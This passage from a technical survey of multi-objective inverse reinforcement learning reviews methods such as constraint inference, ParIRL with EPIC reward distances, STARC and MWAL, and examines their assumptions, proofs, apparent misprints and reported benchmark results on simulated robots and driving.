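Other methods infer which states are forbidden from the states that experts never visit. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) assumes that experts weight the same features differently but must all avoid the same forbidden states. Its method groups unlabelled journeys with expectation-maximisation, as in the previous section, and fits weights to each group. It then tests whether to forbid states that no journey visits. Maximum-entropy IRL gives every possible path some probability,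 so forbidding an unvisited state makes the recorded paths more likely. The method forbids the state if this increase in likelihood exceeds a threshold.

Shah and colleagues tried this on a six-by-six grid with ten journeys from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks. The method recovered each expert's favourite terrain and correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also forbade several ordinary tiles that nobody had visited. The same rule could rule out the compromise if it were applied to actions. If the fitted model gave the compromise a probability of 0.2 per step, forbidding it would raise the log-likelihood of a five-step journey by about 1.1, far above 0.05, one of the thresholds they tested. We cannot tell from the recordings whether an unused option was forbidden, unknown or merely second best for everyone.

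### One set of objectives, several sets of weights

Multi-objective IRL builds the shared structure into the model. Every expert k has the same reward vector but their own weights:

rₖ(s, a) = wₖ₁ · o₁(s, a) + wₖ₂ · o₂(s, a) + …

Here oᵢ is the reward for objective i. If we write each expert's reward as a row of numbers, one for each state-action pair, the table of rewards is the product of a small table of weights and a table of objectives. With ten experts, 1,000 state-action pairs and two objectives, the model needs 2,020 numbers instead of 10,000. Each expert's data can then help estimate the others' rewards, and the model needs only new weights for a new user.

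Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, used a standard technique that approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates weights and rewards together while keeping the weights within their constraints. It criticises earlier methods for assuming known rewards or ignoring those constraints, and reports better estimates on basic benchmark problems.

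Constraints on the weights do not make the factorisation unique. Two experts always fit a model in which each expert's own reward is an objective, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are non-negative and sum to 1. This model does not show what speed or energy is worth, but it gives the same averages of r₁ and r₂ as the true objectives do. A learner with two experts, the setting that Kim and colleagues study, can therefore look for compromises between them without separating the objectives. The true objectives matter for users with more extreme weights than either expert, because a policy that suits such a user can be non-dominated on the true objectives but dominated on the experts' rewards.

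Separating the objectives becomes much easier if someone supplies the weights. On the toy road, suppose the learner knows that the drivers' weights are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and that fast driving is worth 0.26 per step to one and 0.14 to the other. It can solve

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.26

0.2x + 0.8y = 0.14

to get x = 0.3 for speed and y = 0.1 for energy. Without the assumption that x and y are the same for both drivers, there would be two equations and four unknowns.

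In *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) impose this assumption softly. Their method, MOIQ, infers a reward vector for each expert and penalises differences between the vectors, a technique they call reward consensus. If the vectors agree, the learner can apply weights that no expert had. When a demonstration's weights are unknown, another network predicts them from the demonstration itself. Yang and colleagues report that MOIQ is competitive when weight labels are few and noisy, and comes close to the experts' performance when every demonstration is labelled.

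MOIQ extends inverse soft-Q learning, which learns a function Q(s, a), the value of taking an action and then continuing well. The reward follows from Q by subtraction:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ V(s′) ], with V(s) = log( sum over a of exp Q(s, a) )

This avoids training a discriminator against the policy. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the basic method does not identify a unique reward. Many rewards fit the data equally well, and a penalty on the reward only picks one of them. A consensus penalty narrows the choice by requiring the experts' vectors to agree, but vectors that agree can still be wrong.

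Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) share information more loosely in an earlier paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They use prior distributions that express how closely related the experts' goals are likely to be, rather than fixing a common reward vector. This lets the learner pool evidence and still tell the goals apart.

### What several experts reveal about the reward

It is natural to hope that enough experts would remove the ambiguity in IRL. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for this, but their experts differ in their surroundings or discount factors and all share one reward. They also assume that experts maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of size λ. A single such expert is consistent with every reward of the form

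r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[ v(s′) ]

where v can be any function of the state. So there is one free number per state, and the terms in v are the potential shaping from the start of our account with the sign of Φ reversed.

A second expert with the same reward but different dynamics gives a second formula for that reward, with its own unknown function of the state. Setting the two formulas equal produces one linear equation for each state-action pair. With |S| states there are 2|S| unknowns, and the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the equations have rank 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues checked 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, and the equations had the required rank of 35 in all of them.

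Experts who differ only in their weights are less informative. Suppose they all act in the same environment, and we add a shaping term to each objective. Each expert's reward then changes by a weighted sum of shaping terms, which is itself a shaping term, so all the recorded behaviour remains optimal. With two objectives, 2|S| numbers remain free however many experts we add. This is harmless in the original environment, where shaping leaves the best policy for every weighting unchanged, but it can matter if the learner uses the objectives in an environment with different dynamics, where the same terms may no longer cancel.

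Observing experts in different environments doesn't always identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can do so if some part of the state, such as the wind, changes independently of everything else, including the experts' actions. The experts may still provide enough information for the less demanding goal of training an optimal policy in a new environment. In the paper's windy grid, four experts under different wind patterns were enough to do this for a new pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

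Knowing the reward's features also helps identify it. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the equations from two experts had rank 552, but identifying the reward required rank 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known accounting quantities, the two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

The entropy bonus is important to these results because it makes experts take every action at least occasionally. In the one-state example, an expert with weights (0.9, 0.1) and λ = 0.2 would take A 58 per cent of the time, the compromise 41 per cent and B 1 per cent. The logarithms of these frequencies are −0.55, −0.88 and −4.55. Averaging them with the mirror-image expert's gives −0.88 for the compromise and −2.55 for both A and B. The learner would select the compromise even with a separate reward for each action, because both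 experts have shown that it is their second choice, which they could not do if they always took their first.

### What comparisons add

Another way to learn about second choices is to ask for them. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, model a person who compares two policies or journeys. If Δ is the difference between their vector returns, the person prefers the first with probability

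1 / ( 1 + exp(−η · w · Δ) )

where η controls how reliable the answers are. When the two options are nearly equal in value, the answer is close to a coin toss, so even the errors carry information about how much the person cares. Logistic regression then estimates w. The differences must cover every direction in the space of objectives, since comparing only journeys that use equal energy would reveal nothing about its weight.

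This method recovers the weights but not the objectives. Cherukuri and Lala describe the reward vector as hidden, yet their algorithm computes Δ from vector returns it already has. In their test, a simulated thermostat balanced energy efficiency against comfort. The true weights were (0.3, 0.7), and the method recovered (0.232, 0.768) on average. An error of this size is harmless if the same policy is best for both sets of weights, as it would be in the one-state example.

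They also tested the method against ordinary logistic regression, which estimates a single set of weights. The total error was 0.136 against 0.139, so nearly all the accuracy comes from the comparison data. Their method samples a range of plausible weights and optimises a policy for each, which yields several trade-offs instead of one.

Cherukuri and Lala claim that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d/ε², where d is the number of objectives and ε is the permitted error in the weights. Halving the error would then take four times as many comparisons. Their proof supports only d/ε⁴, which would mean sixteen times as many. An error of ε in the weights requires an error of about ε² in the loss, and they omit this squaring from the final count. The claim may still be correct, because d/ε² is typical of logistic regression.

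Even with unlimited comparisons of this kind, a learner can infer only one weighted sum for each person. It can learn the objectives themselves by asking about each one separately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits a separate reward function for each value, using comparisons of how well different journeys serve that value. If people compared coasting with fast driving, once on speed and once on energy, their answers would supply much of the information missing from the drivers' recordings, but someone would first have to include coasting among the options.

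### When the assumptions fail

Requiring all experts to share the same objectives still allows them to care about different things. If only one driver cares about the view, the model can include scenery as an objective and give every other driver a weight of zero on it. But each objective that matters to only one expert adds a row of parameters that can be estimated only from that expert's data. With as many objectives as experts, the model amounts to fitting each expert separately.

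Fixed linear weights are a stronger assumption. Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge that real preferences may be non-linear, or may put one objective strictly ahead of another. For example, if the compromise is worth (0.4, 0.4), an expert who never randomises and maximises the smaller of the two returns always chooses it. No non-negative weights explain that choice, but negative weights can. With a weight of −1 on each objective, the compromise scores −0.8 and the alternatives score −1. A learner that allows negative weights would therefore wrongly conclude that the expert disliked both objectives.

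The weights may also change during a journey, for example when a driver hurries until the battery runs low. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet allow several reward functions to produce a single trajectory. A method that assumes one weighting per expert would average the weights of the two phases, much as pooling averages the weights of two drivers.

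Near-optimality is the hardest assumption to check, since an expert may act consistently only because they don't know of a better option. If an expert values both objectives equally but always takes A because they have never discovered the compromise, the learner will infer a weight of more than 5/6 on the first objective and carry that error into every average that includes this expert. Asking the expert to compare a few options could expose the error, since they would choose the compromise once they saw it.

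Reward averaging also doesn't keep the policy close to the demonstrations in the usual sense. The policy may share no action with either expert, as happens when it chooses the compromise. The averaged reward does lie between the rewards inferred for the two experts, but a small change in reward can change the best policy a lot. For example, the best action is A when the weight on the first objective is 0.84, but the compromise when the weight is 0.83.

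## Keeping a new reward at set distances from earlier ones

ParIRL, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses a neural network to learn the new reward, rather than computing it as a weighted average of two inferred rewards. It controls only how far the new reward lies from the two earlier ones. Repeating this produces a series of policies meant to run along the Pareto front from one expert to the other. The method requires recordings labelled by expert and an environment in which to train its policies, but it doesn't require anyone to name the objectives or supply rewards.

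### From two experts to a series of policies

The procedure starts from the experts and works inwards:

1. Run adversarial IRL (AIRL) on each expert's recordings separately, which gives two rewards, r₁ and r₂, and a policy for each. Run both policies to collect new data.
2. Copy r₁ and its policy. Continue training the copies on the pooled data of both policies, with a penalty that keeps the new reward close to r₁ while moving it slightly towards r₂.
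3. Do the same with copies of r₂ and its policy.
4. Collect data with the two new policies, put them and their rewards in the place of the old pair, and return to step 2.

Each round adds two policies to the set. The experts' recordings play no part after the first step.

In step 2, training adjusts the new reward r to maximise the usual discriminator objective minus the penalty:

E_policy[log(1 − D)] + E_pool[log D] − β · [ (ε₁ − d(r, r₁))² + (ε₂ − d(r, r₂))² ]

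Here D is the discriminator built from r, d is a distance between reward functions, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the target distances. Kim and colleagues set β to 9, so missing one target by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the penalty and missing it by 0.3 adds 0.81. For comparison, the first two terms add up to −1.39 when the discriminator does no better than chance. The targets therefore influence the reward without fully determining it. Without the penalty, step 2 would be ordinary AIRL on an equal blend of two policies' data, which tends to produce an average of the two policies.

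The choice of targets relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that, for any proper distance, a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one.

d(r₁, r₂) ≤ d(r, r₁) + d(r, r₂)

Kim and colleagues make the two targets add up to d(r₁, r₂), the smallest total that the inequality allows. They want a small total because their bound on the new policy's losses grows with both distances. The target for the nearer reward is a small constant, and the other target is the remainder. If r₁ and r₂ are 0.70 apart and the constant is 0.05, the targets in step 2 are 0.05 and 0.65. (The published algorithm refers to a general formula for any number of rewards, which as printed counts every pair twice. It would put the second target at 1.35, although the distance in question never exceeds 1, so this is presumably a misprint.)

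### One policy that takes preference weights

The series has gaps between its policies. Kim and colleagues fill them by training a single new policy on data from the whole series, a step called distillation. This policy takes preference weights as an extra input, so a user can change the weights while it runs.

The new policy is a diffusion model. It starts from random noise and turns it into an action over 50 steps, with a network that predicts the noise to remove. During training, the network sees a state, preference weights and an action with noise added to it, and learns to predict that noise. It also learns a version of the prediction that ignores the weights. The final prediction combines the two versions:

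(1 − δ) · prediction with weights + δ · prediction without weights

At the main setting, δ = 1.2, this formula gives a negative coefficient to the prediction made with the weights. The usual formula for this technique instead amplifies the weights' influence, so the signs are probably another misprint.

Kim and colleagues put the policies in order and assign the training data's preference weights by position, spaced evenly along the series, rather than measuring them. A user who asks for 30 per cent speed therefore gets behaviour from 30 per cent of the way along the series, which may not be the best behaviour for someone whose true weight on speed is 0.3.

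### Turning a correlation into a distance

ParIRL measures the distance between reward functions with EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC is designed to ignore rescaling and potential shaping, which change the reward values but not the best policy. Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor way to compare them because it counts these changes as differences.

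EPIC first removes the shaping. It replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S, A and S′ are a state, an action and a next state, drawn independently at random. Suppose shaping raises the potential of state s by 5. This lowers R(s, a, s′) by 5, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 5. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term for s′ works in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

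The second step compares the two cleaned rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, the distance is

d = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward changes nothing. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate EPIC with two rewards on a small grid, one of which puts a cliff beside the path. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best policy, so comparing trained policies would suggest that the rewards are equivalent. On a slippery grid, the cliff makes a longer route worthwhile. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

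In the one-state example, removing the shaping means subtracting the average reward. With weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on the true objectives, the inferred rewards have a correlation of −0.62 and lie 0.90 apart. The reward midway between them ranks the compromise first, as reward averaging did.

If each inferred reward instead gives 1 to its expert's action and 0 to the other two, the distance between them is 0.87. A reward that gives 1 to the compromise and 0 to A and B lies 0.87 from both, so its distances add up to twice the target total and the penalty discourages the compromise. Like reward averaging, ParIRL therefore relies on inferred rewards that generalise sensibly to actions nobody demonstrated.

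### A target that no intermediate reward can meet

EPIC has a simple geometric form. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove that it equals half the straight-line distance between two points on a sphere. Each point represents a reward after removing its shaping and dividing by its size. If the angle between the points, seen from the centre, is θ, then ρ = cos θ and

d = sin(θ / 2)

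The proof assumes that the random draws in the first step come from the same distribution as the transitions in the second. ParIRL uses uniform draws in the first step and the policies' data in the second. The picture still applies, because the Pearson correlation subtracts each reward's average anyway.

The distances from a new reward to r₁ and r₂ add up to the target total only if the new reward lies on the straight line between them. Standardised rewards lie on a sphere, and that line runs through the inside, so r₁ and r₂ are the only standardised rewards on it. For any other reward, the distances add up to more than the target. The table gives the excess when r₁ and r₂ are at a right angle and the new reward lies on the shortest arc between them.

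| Angle from r₁ | Distance to r₁ | Distance to r₂ | Total | Excess over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 | none |
| 10° | 0.087 | 0.643 | 0.730 | 3% |
| 22.5° | 0.195 | 0.556 | 0.751 | 6% |
| 45° | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.765 | 8% |

This mismatch does little harm with two experts. Suppose the constant is 0.087, which corresponds to a step of 10 degrees and leaves 0.620 for the other target. The penalty is smallest at about 11.3 degrees, where it is only 0.003 even after multiplying by β. Measuring the angle itself would remove the mismatch, since 10 and 80 degrees add up to 90.

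Every point on the arc between two standardised rewards is, apart from its scale, a weighted sum of them. At 11.3 degrees from one of them, the shares are about 83 and 17 per cent. Kim and colleagues contrast ParIRL with work that explores linear combinations of rewards, but their penalty is lowest when the new reward is such a combination. Anything else in the new reward comes from the discriminator, imperfect training or errors in estimating the distance.

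### What the regret bound covers

Regret is the return that a policy loses compared with the best one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits it. If a policy is optimal for reward R′ but we judge it by R, then

regret ≤ 16K · ‖R‖ · d(R, R′) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward, and K is large if optimal policies make some transitions far more often than the coverage distribution does. The result applies even in an environment with different dynamics, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that matter there.

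Kim and colleagues extend this to a user with preference weights w₁ and w₂. They write the regret under the weighted reward R as a weighted sum of regrets under r₁ and r₂. They then compare the policy with the best one for each reward separately, which can only make the total larger, and apply a version of the earlier bound to each part:

regret ≤ 32‖R‖ · [ α/(1 − γ) · ( w₁d(r, r₁) + w₂d(r, r₂) ) + LΔ ]

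Here α is at least 2, L limits how sharply the rewards vary, and Δ measures how far the new policy's transitions lie from the coverage distribution.

The theorem defines R as a weighted sum of the true objectives, but the first line of the proof substitutes the inferred rewards, r₁ and r₂. The bound therefore limits the loss on a mixture of r₁ and r₂, and does not cover errors in the rewards AIRL infers. The final step also replaces the sizes of r₁ and r₂ with a multiple of the size of their weighted sum, which fails if the two rewards largely cancel out.

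Even for the inferred rewards, the constants make the bound loose. Suppose R is always +1 or −1, so no policy can lose more than 2/(1 − γ). With Δ = 0 and α = 2, the bound is below this maximum only if the weighted distance is less than 1/32. For a user with equal weights, the triangle inequality makes the weighted distance at least half of d(r₁, r₂). The bound can therefore be below the maximum for this user only if r₁ and r₂ are within about 7 degrees of each other, meaning that the experts hardly disagree.

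The bound is not lower for intermediate rewards, although Kim and colleagues say that their training objective directly optimises it. When r₁ and r₂ are at a right angle and weighted equally, the weighted distance is 0.354 if the new reward copies either one and 0.383 if it lies halfway between them. A learner that minimised the bound would therefore copy one of the experts. This may explain why Kim and colleagues found training unstable when they penalised the weighted distance directly. The target distances place the policies between the experts, and the bound gives no reason to choose one set of targets over another.

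### How far to trust AIRL's rewards

Using inferred rewards in place of true ones matters because AIRL's rewards can be badly wrong. Gleave and colleagues tested several ways of learning a reward in a maze where a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. On transitions from random behaviour, rewards learned from numerical labels and from preference comparisons were 0.04 and 0.07 from the true reward. An AIRL reward that depended only on the state was 0.57 away, and one that also depended on the action was 0.78 away. A distance of 0.78 implies a correlation of about −0.2 with the true reward, so this reward was slightly worse than an unrelated one.

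Policies trained from scratch on the two AIRL rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. Yet the policies AIRL had trained alongside its rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made but not on others.

After the first step, ParIRL starts each new policy and reward from copies of earlier ones and changes them in small increments. This may keep the policy where its reward is reliable, but it could also prevent ParIRL from finding a compromise very different from anything the experts did.

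### Later criticism of EPIC

EPIC's random draws can pair a state with a next state that no real movement could reach from it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training data cannot include such a transition, so the learned reward for it is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes it in the comparison.

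Wulfe and colleagues show that this can reverse a ranking. On a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from numerical labels produced a policy with a return of 82.3, compared with 32.8 for a reward learned from preferences. Using transitions from random behaviour, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true one, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the better reward. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that the robot could nearly always reach. It ranked the rewards correctly, with a distance of 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse.

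ParIRL could have the same problem, since it draws 512 states, actions and next states independently from uniform distributions. DARD might not be better, because Wulfe and colleagues found that it works poorly when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as they often do in robotic tasks with short time steps and smooth rewards.

Skalse and colleagues, who include EPIC's first author, criticise the guarantee. They argue that regret should be measured relative to the difference between the best and worst possible returns. A reward can contain large numbers even when every policy earns nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to those numbers can be most of that difference. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on regret measured this way.

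They also prove that two rewards can be some distance apart under EPIC even if they rank all policies identically in every environment. ParIRL could therefore move a reward by the required distance and get no new behaviour. Gleave and colleagues had already acknowledged that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances with limits in both directions. Like EPIC, these distances ignore shaping and scale. They also ignore how a reward varies across the possible outcomes of an action, as long as its average stays the same. For example, giving a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes an action is equivalent to giving 2 for an outcome that occurs half the time, and 0 otherwise. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

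Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance.

Kim and colleagues say that ParIRL could replace EPIC with any distance that limits regret, which makes STARC an obvious candidate. But ParIRL needs the distances themselves to be accurate, not just their ranking. When Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling on a simulated robot arm, they got 0.90 instead of 0 for two equivalent rewards and 1.71 instead of 2 for two opposite rewards. Errors this large would make a target distance such as 0.05 nearly meaningless.

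A better distance measure would not ensure evenly spaced policies either. As the one-state example showed, equal steps in reward can leave behaviour unchanged for a while and then change it abruptly.

### Results on simulated tasks

Kim and colleagues tested ParIRL on a simple car and on simulated robots that swim, run on two legs or walk on four. Four of the six tasks involve a trade-off between speed and energy use, and MO-AntXY involves one between speeds in two different directions. In the sixth task, the car can move in three directions, and its speed in each is a separate objective.

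The experts were policies from PGMORL, an algorithm that trains on the true rewards for many preference weights. ParIRL received data from only two of them. The complete set from PGMORL served as an oracle, intended as an upper limit on performance. The baselines, including AIRL, blended the two datasets in various proportions, trained one policy on each blend, and produced as many policies as ParIRL. The table gives the average hypervolume over three random seeds. Higher is better, but only values for the same task are comparable.

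| Task | AIRL on blends | ParIRL | ParIRL after distillation | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Car | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
| MO-Swimmer | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| MO-Cheetah | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.09 |
| MO-Ant | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 6.30 |
| MO-AntXY | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 | 6.78 |
| Car, three objectives | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 | 2.89 |

Before distillation, ParIRL beat AIRL on all five two-objective tasks, by about 16 per cent on average. On MO-AntXY it closed 38 per cent of the gap between AIRL and the oracle, and distillation raised this to 49 per cent. The results come from only three seeds, but the difference of 0.88 on that task was much larger than the standard deviations, which were 0.19 for AIRL and 0.09 for ParIRL.

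On MO-Cheetah, the distilled policy scored higher than the oracle, although it had no access to a reward. The oracle therefore only approximates the Pareto front, and ParIRL's true distance from the front may be larger than the distance in the table.

Kim and colleagues also report sparsity, because hypervolume does not measure how evenly the policies cover the front. Sparsity is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring returns on each objective, divided by the number of gaps. For the toy road's three returns, (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. Adding a return halfway along each gap lowers it to 0.5. On the two-objective tasks, sparsity ranged from 0.37 to 2.34 for AIRL and from 0.06 to 0.26 for ParIRL, and was 0.01 after distillation. Low sparsity is only useful alongside a high hypervolume, because a cluster of bad policies also has small gaps.

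Their third measure, coherence, is new. It is the share of policy pairs in which the policy that does better on the first objective does no better on the second. AIRL scored between 0.70 and 0.91, and ParIRL between 0.92 and 0.99. A score of 1 means that no policy in the set beats another on both objectives, but better policies may exist outside the set. For example, mixtures of fast and slow driving are perfectly coherent, even though coasting dominates many of them.

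Kim and colleagues also report that ParIRL needed 13 to 25 per cent as many training steps as the IRL baselines, because each policy started from a neighbouring one.

### Three objectives

With three experts, ParIRL before distillation did no better than AIRL, perhaps partly because of how it sets the targets. For three rewards, the target total is half the sum of the three distances between them. If the rewards are all at right angles, this is 1.06. But a reward 10 degrees from one of them, in the direction of the other two, has distances of 0.09, 0.66 and 0.66, totalling 1.41. Even the point midway between all three has a total of 1.38.

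So the targets are much further out of reach than with two rewards. If the two larger targets are equal, the penalty is smallest about 25 degrees, instead of 10, from the starting reward, so the series moves inwards faster than intended.

The shape of the front may also matter. With two objectives, the front is a curve, which two series of policies can cover by starting at opposite ends. With three, it is a surface, and three series that head for the middle would leave most of it empty. This would also explain why distillation helped more here, raising the hypervolume by about half, compared with an average of 7 per cent for two objectives.

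### Where the gains come from

Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method on two tasks and measured the hypervolume before distillation.

| Version | MO-Cheetah | MO-AntXY |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL on blends | 4.25 | 4.49 |
| ParIRL with mean squared error as the distance | 3.37 | 2.28 |
| ParIRL with Pearson distance but no removal of shaping | 4.02 | 4.96 |
| ParIRL without recursion | 4.17 | 4.10 |
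| Full ParIRL | 4.97 | 5.37 |

Without recursion, ParIRL did worse than AIRL on both tasks, so the distance penalty alone is not enough to escape the average. This is probably because a single round has to move the reward and the policy a long way at once, while the discriminator still favours the pooled behaviour. Removing the shaping also mattered, particularly on MO-Cheetah.

In a separate test, Kim and colleagues replaced the target distances with a penalty on the weighted sum of the distances. The hypervolume fell from 5.37 to 5.10 on MO-Car and from 4.97 to 4.34 on MO-Cheetah.

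Distillation was consistently useful only with the diffusion model. When behavioural cloning replaced it, the hypervolume was 4.52 on MO-Swimmer, no better than the 4.56 before distillation, and 5.48 on MO-AntXY. Some of the gain from distillation may come from having a denser set of policies, since adding a policy can raise the hypervolume but never lower it. Distilling the AIRL policies in the same way would have made the comparison fairer.

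The scoring also affects the comparison with AIRL. Before calculating hypervolume and sparsity, Kim and colleagues dropped policies that were out of order, such as one trained for more speed that turned out slower than its neighbour. Dropping them makes sense for a user who chooses by preference weights. But an out-of-order policy can still be non-dominated, and dropping it then lowers the hypervolume and can widen the gaps between the remaining policies. Since AIRL's policies were less coherent, the rule probably worsened AIRL's results more.

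The most important missing comparison is with a plain weighted sum of r₁ and r₂. ParIRL already has both rewards after its first step, so a learner could standardise them, try a range of weights and train a policy for each, starting each policy from the neighbouring one as ParIRL does. The penalty on the weighted sum of distances is a different test, because it still trains a new reward. The distance penalty also favours a weighted sum of rewards, as the geometry shows. If the plain weighted sum did equally well, the gains would come from keeping the experts' rewards separate and training in small steps, and the distance targets would be unnecessary.

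### Driving in CARLA

Kim and colleagues also applied ParIRL to CARLA, a driving simulator. The two experts were versions of the simulator's rule-based driver with different maximum speeds. In comfort mode the car drove slowly and stayed in its lane, and in sport mode it accelerated and changed lanes to overtake.

ParIRL produced several intermediate drivers from these recordings. Drivers closer to sport mode went faster, used more energy and changed lanes more often, with the number of changes ranging from zero to two. One driver in the middle kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once.

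These examples show that ParIRL can produce a recognisable range of styles from camera and lidar input. Kim and colleagues don't report hypervolume or a comparison with the true front for this task, so it is unclear whether the intermediate drivers are better than a mixture of the two modes. The rule-based experts may also have been suboptimal for every weighting of speed and energy. If so, even a perfect copy of one could be dominated.

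## Learning to dominate the demonstrations

ParIRL needs each recording to be labelled with the expert that produced it. Other methods can use an unlabelled pool, but they need a list of the objectives and the direction in which each one is better. For the toy road, the objectives would be speed and energy saved, and more of each is better. The learner can then score any policy on each objective and compare it with the demonstrations, even one that does something nobody demonstrated. To find such policies, it also needs a model or simulator of the environment.

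### Maximising the smallest improvement

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), describe a game between the learner and an imaginary opponent. The learner picks a policy π, and the opponent picks the preference weights w that make this policy look worst beside the demonstrations. The value of the game is

v* = max over π, min over w: [ w · μ(π) − w · μ̂ ]

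Here μ̂ is the average of the demonstrations' feature totals, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the objective that the policy improves least, so the learner maximises its smallest improvement over the average demonstration.

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then choose the best policy for the opponent's weights, which scores at least as well as the demonstrations.

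In the one-state example, an equal mix of the two experts averages (0.5, 0.5) per step. The compromise earns (5/6, 5/6), which is 1/3 better on both objectives, and no other policy improves both by more than that. If 80 per cent of the data come from the first expert, the average is (0.8, 0.2). The best policy then takes action A 60 per cent of the time and the compromise 40 per cent, earning (0.93, 0.33), which is 0.13 better than the data on both objectives.

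In general, the improvement in this example is two-thirds of the minority expert's share of the data. The mixture proportions determine the learner's trade-off, as they did with feature matching, but the resulting policy is now on the Pareto front.

Syed and Schapire solve the game with an algorithm called MWAL:

1. Start with equal weights on the objectives.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the current weights.
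3. Compare this policy with the average demonstration, and reduce the weight on each objective by more the better the policy does on it. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random before each run.

With the 80/20 data, equal weights favour the compromise, which beats the average by 0.03 on the first objective and 0.63 on the second. The weight then moves towards the first objective because the margin there is smaller. Once that objective has more than 5/6 of the weight, A becomes the best action. A gains 0.2 on the first objective but loses 0.2 on the second, so the weight moves back towards the second. Over many rounds, A accounts for about 60 per cent of the policies and the compromise for about 40 per cent.

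Syed and Schapire prove that, with high probability, the mixture's return is at least the expert's return plus v* minus a small error ε. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, this one does not limit how much the mixture can improve on the expert. The number of rounds needed grows with the logarithm of the number of objectives. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 and no other sources of error, the formula gives about 2,800 rounds for two objectives and 12,100 for twenty.

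### When one objective cannot improve

The learner's best policy in this game also maximises the weighted sum of the objectives under the opponent's best weights. In the 80/20 case these weights are 5/6 and 1/6, both positive, so the policy is non-dominated. If some weights are zero, the game guarantees only weak Pareto optimality.

This happens when the demonstrations already do as well as possible on some objective. No policy can improve on that objective, so v* is zero. Every policy that is no worse than the average demonstration on any objective then attains v*, including one that copies the average.

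Syed and Schapire's driving experiment contains such a case. An expert on a simulated three-lane highway always drove at top speed and never left the road, but collided with other cars 1.1 times per second. No learner could beat the expert on speed or on staying on the road, so the theorem guaranteed only that the learner would do about as well as the expert overall. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm performed at about that level. MWAL kept the same speed and reduced collisions to 0.5 per second, which was better than its guarantee.

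Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, suggests why. Under certain technical assumptions, this kind of algorithm finds lexicographically optimal solutions. The term usually means that a solution maximises the smallest improvement, then the second smallest, and so on. Such a solution must be non-dominated, because any policy that dominated it would rank higher.

Another expert drove slowly and deliberately hit cars and left the road. From these demonstrations, MWAL learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. Syed and Schapire then ran it without demonstrations, replacing the expert's average with zero, and report the same results. The bad expert's recordings apparently added no information beyond the list of features. In the one-state example, too, the learner would choose the compromise without any data. The learner uses the demonstrations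 only as a baseline for measuring improvement, so they affect which trade-off it chooses but not necessarily how good its policy is.

### What it is worth to know the direction

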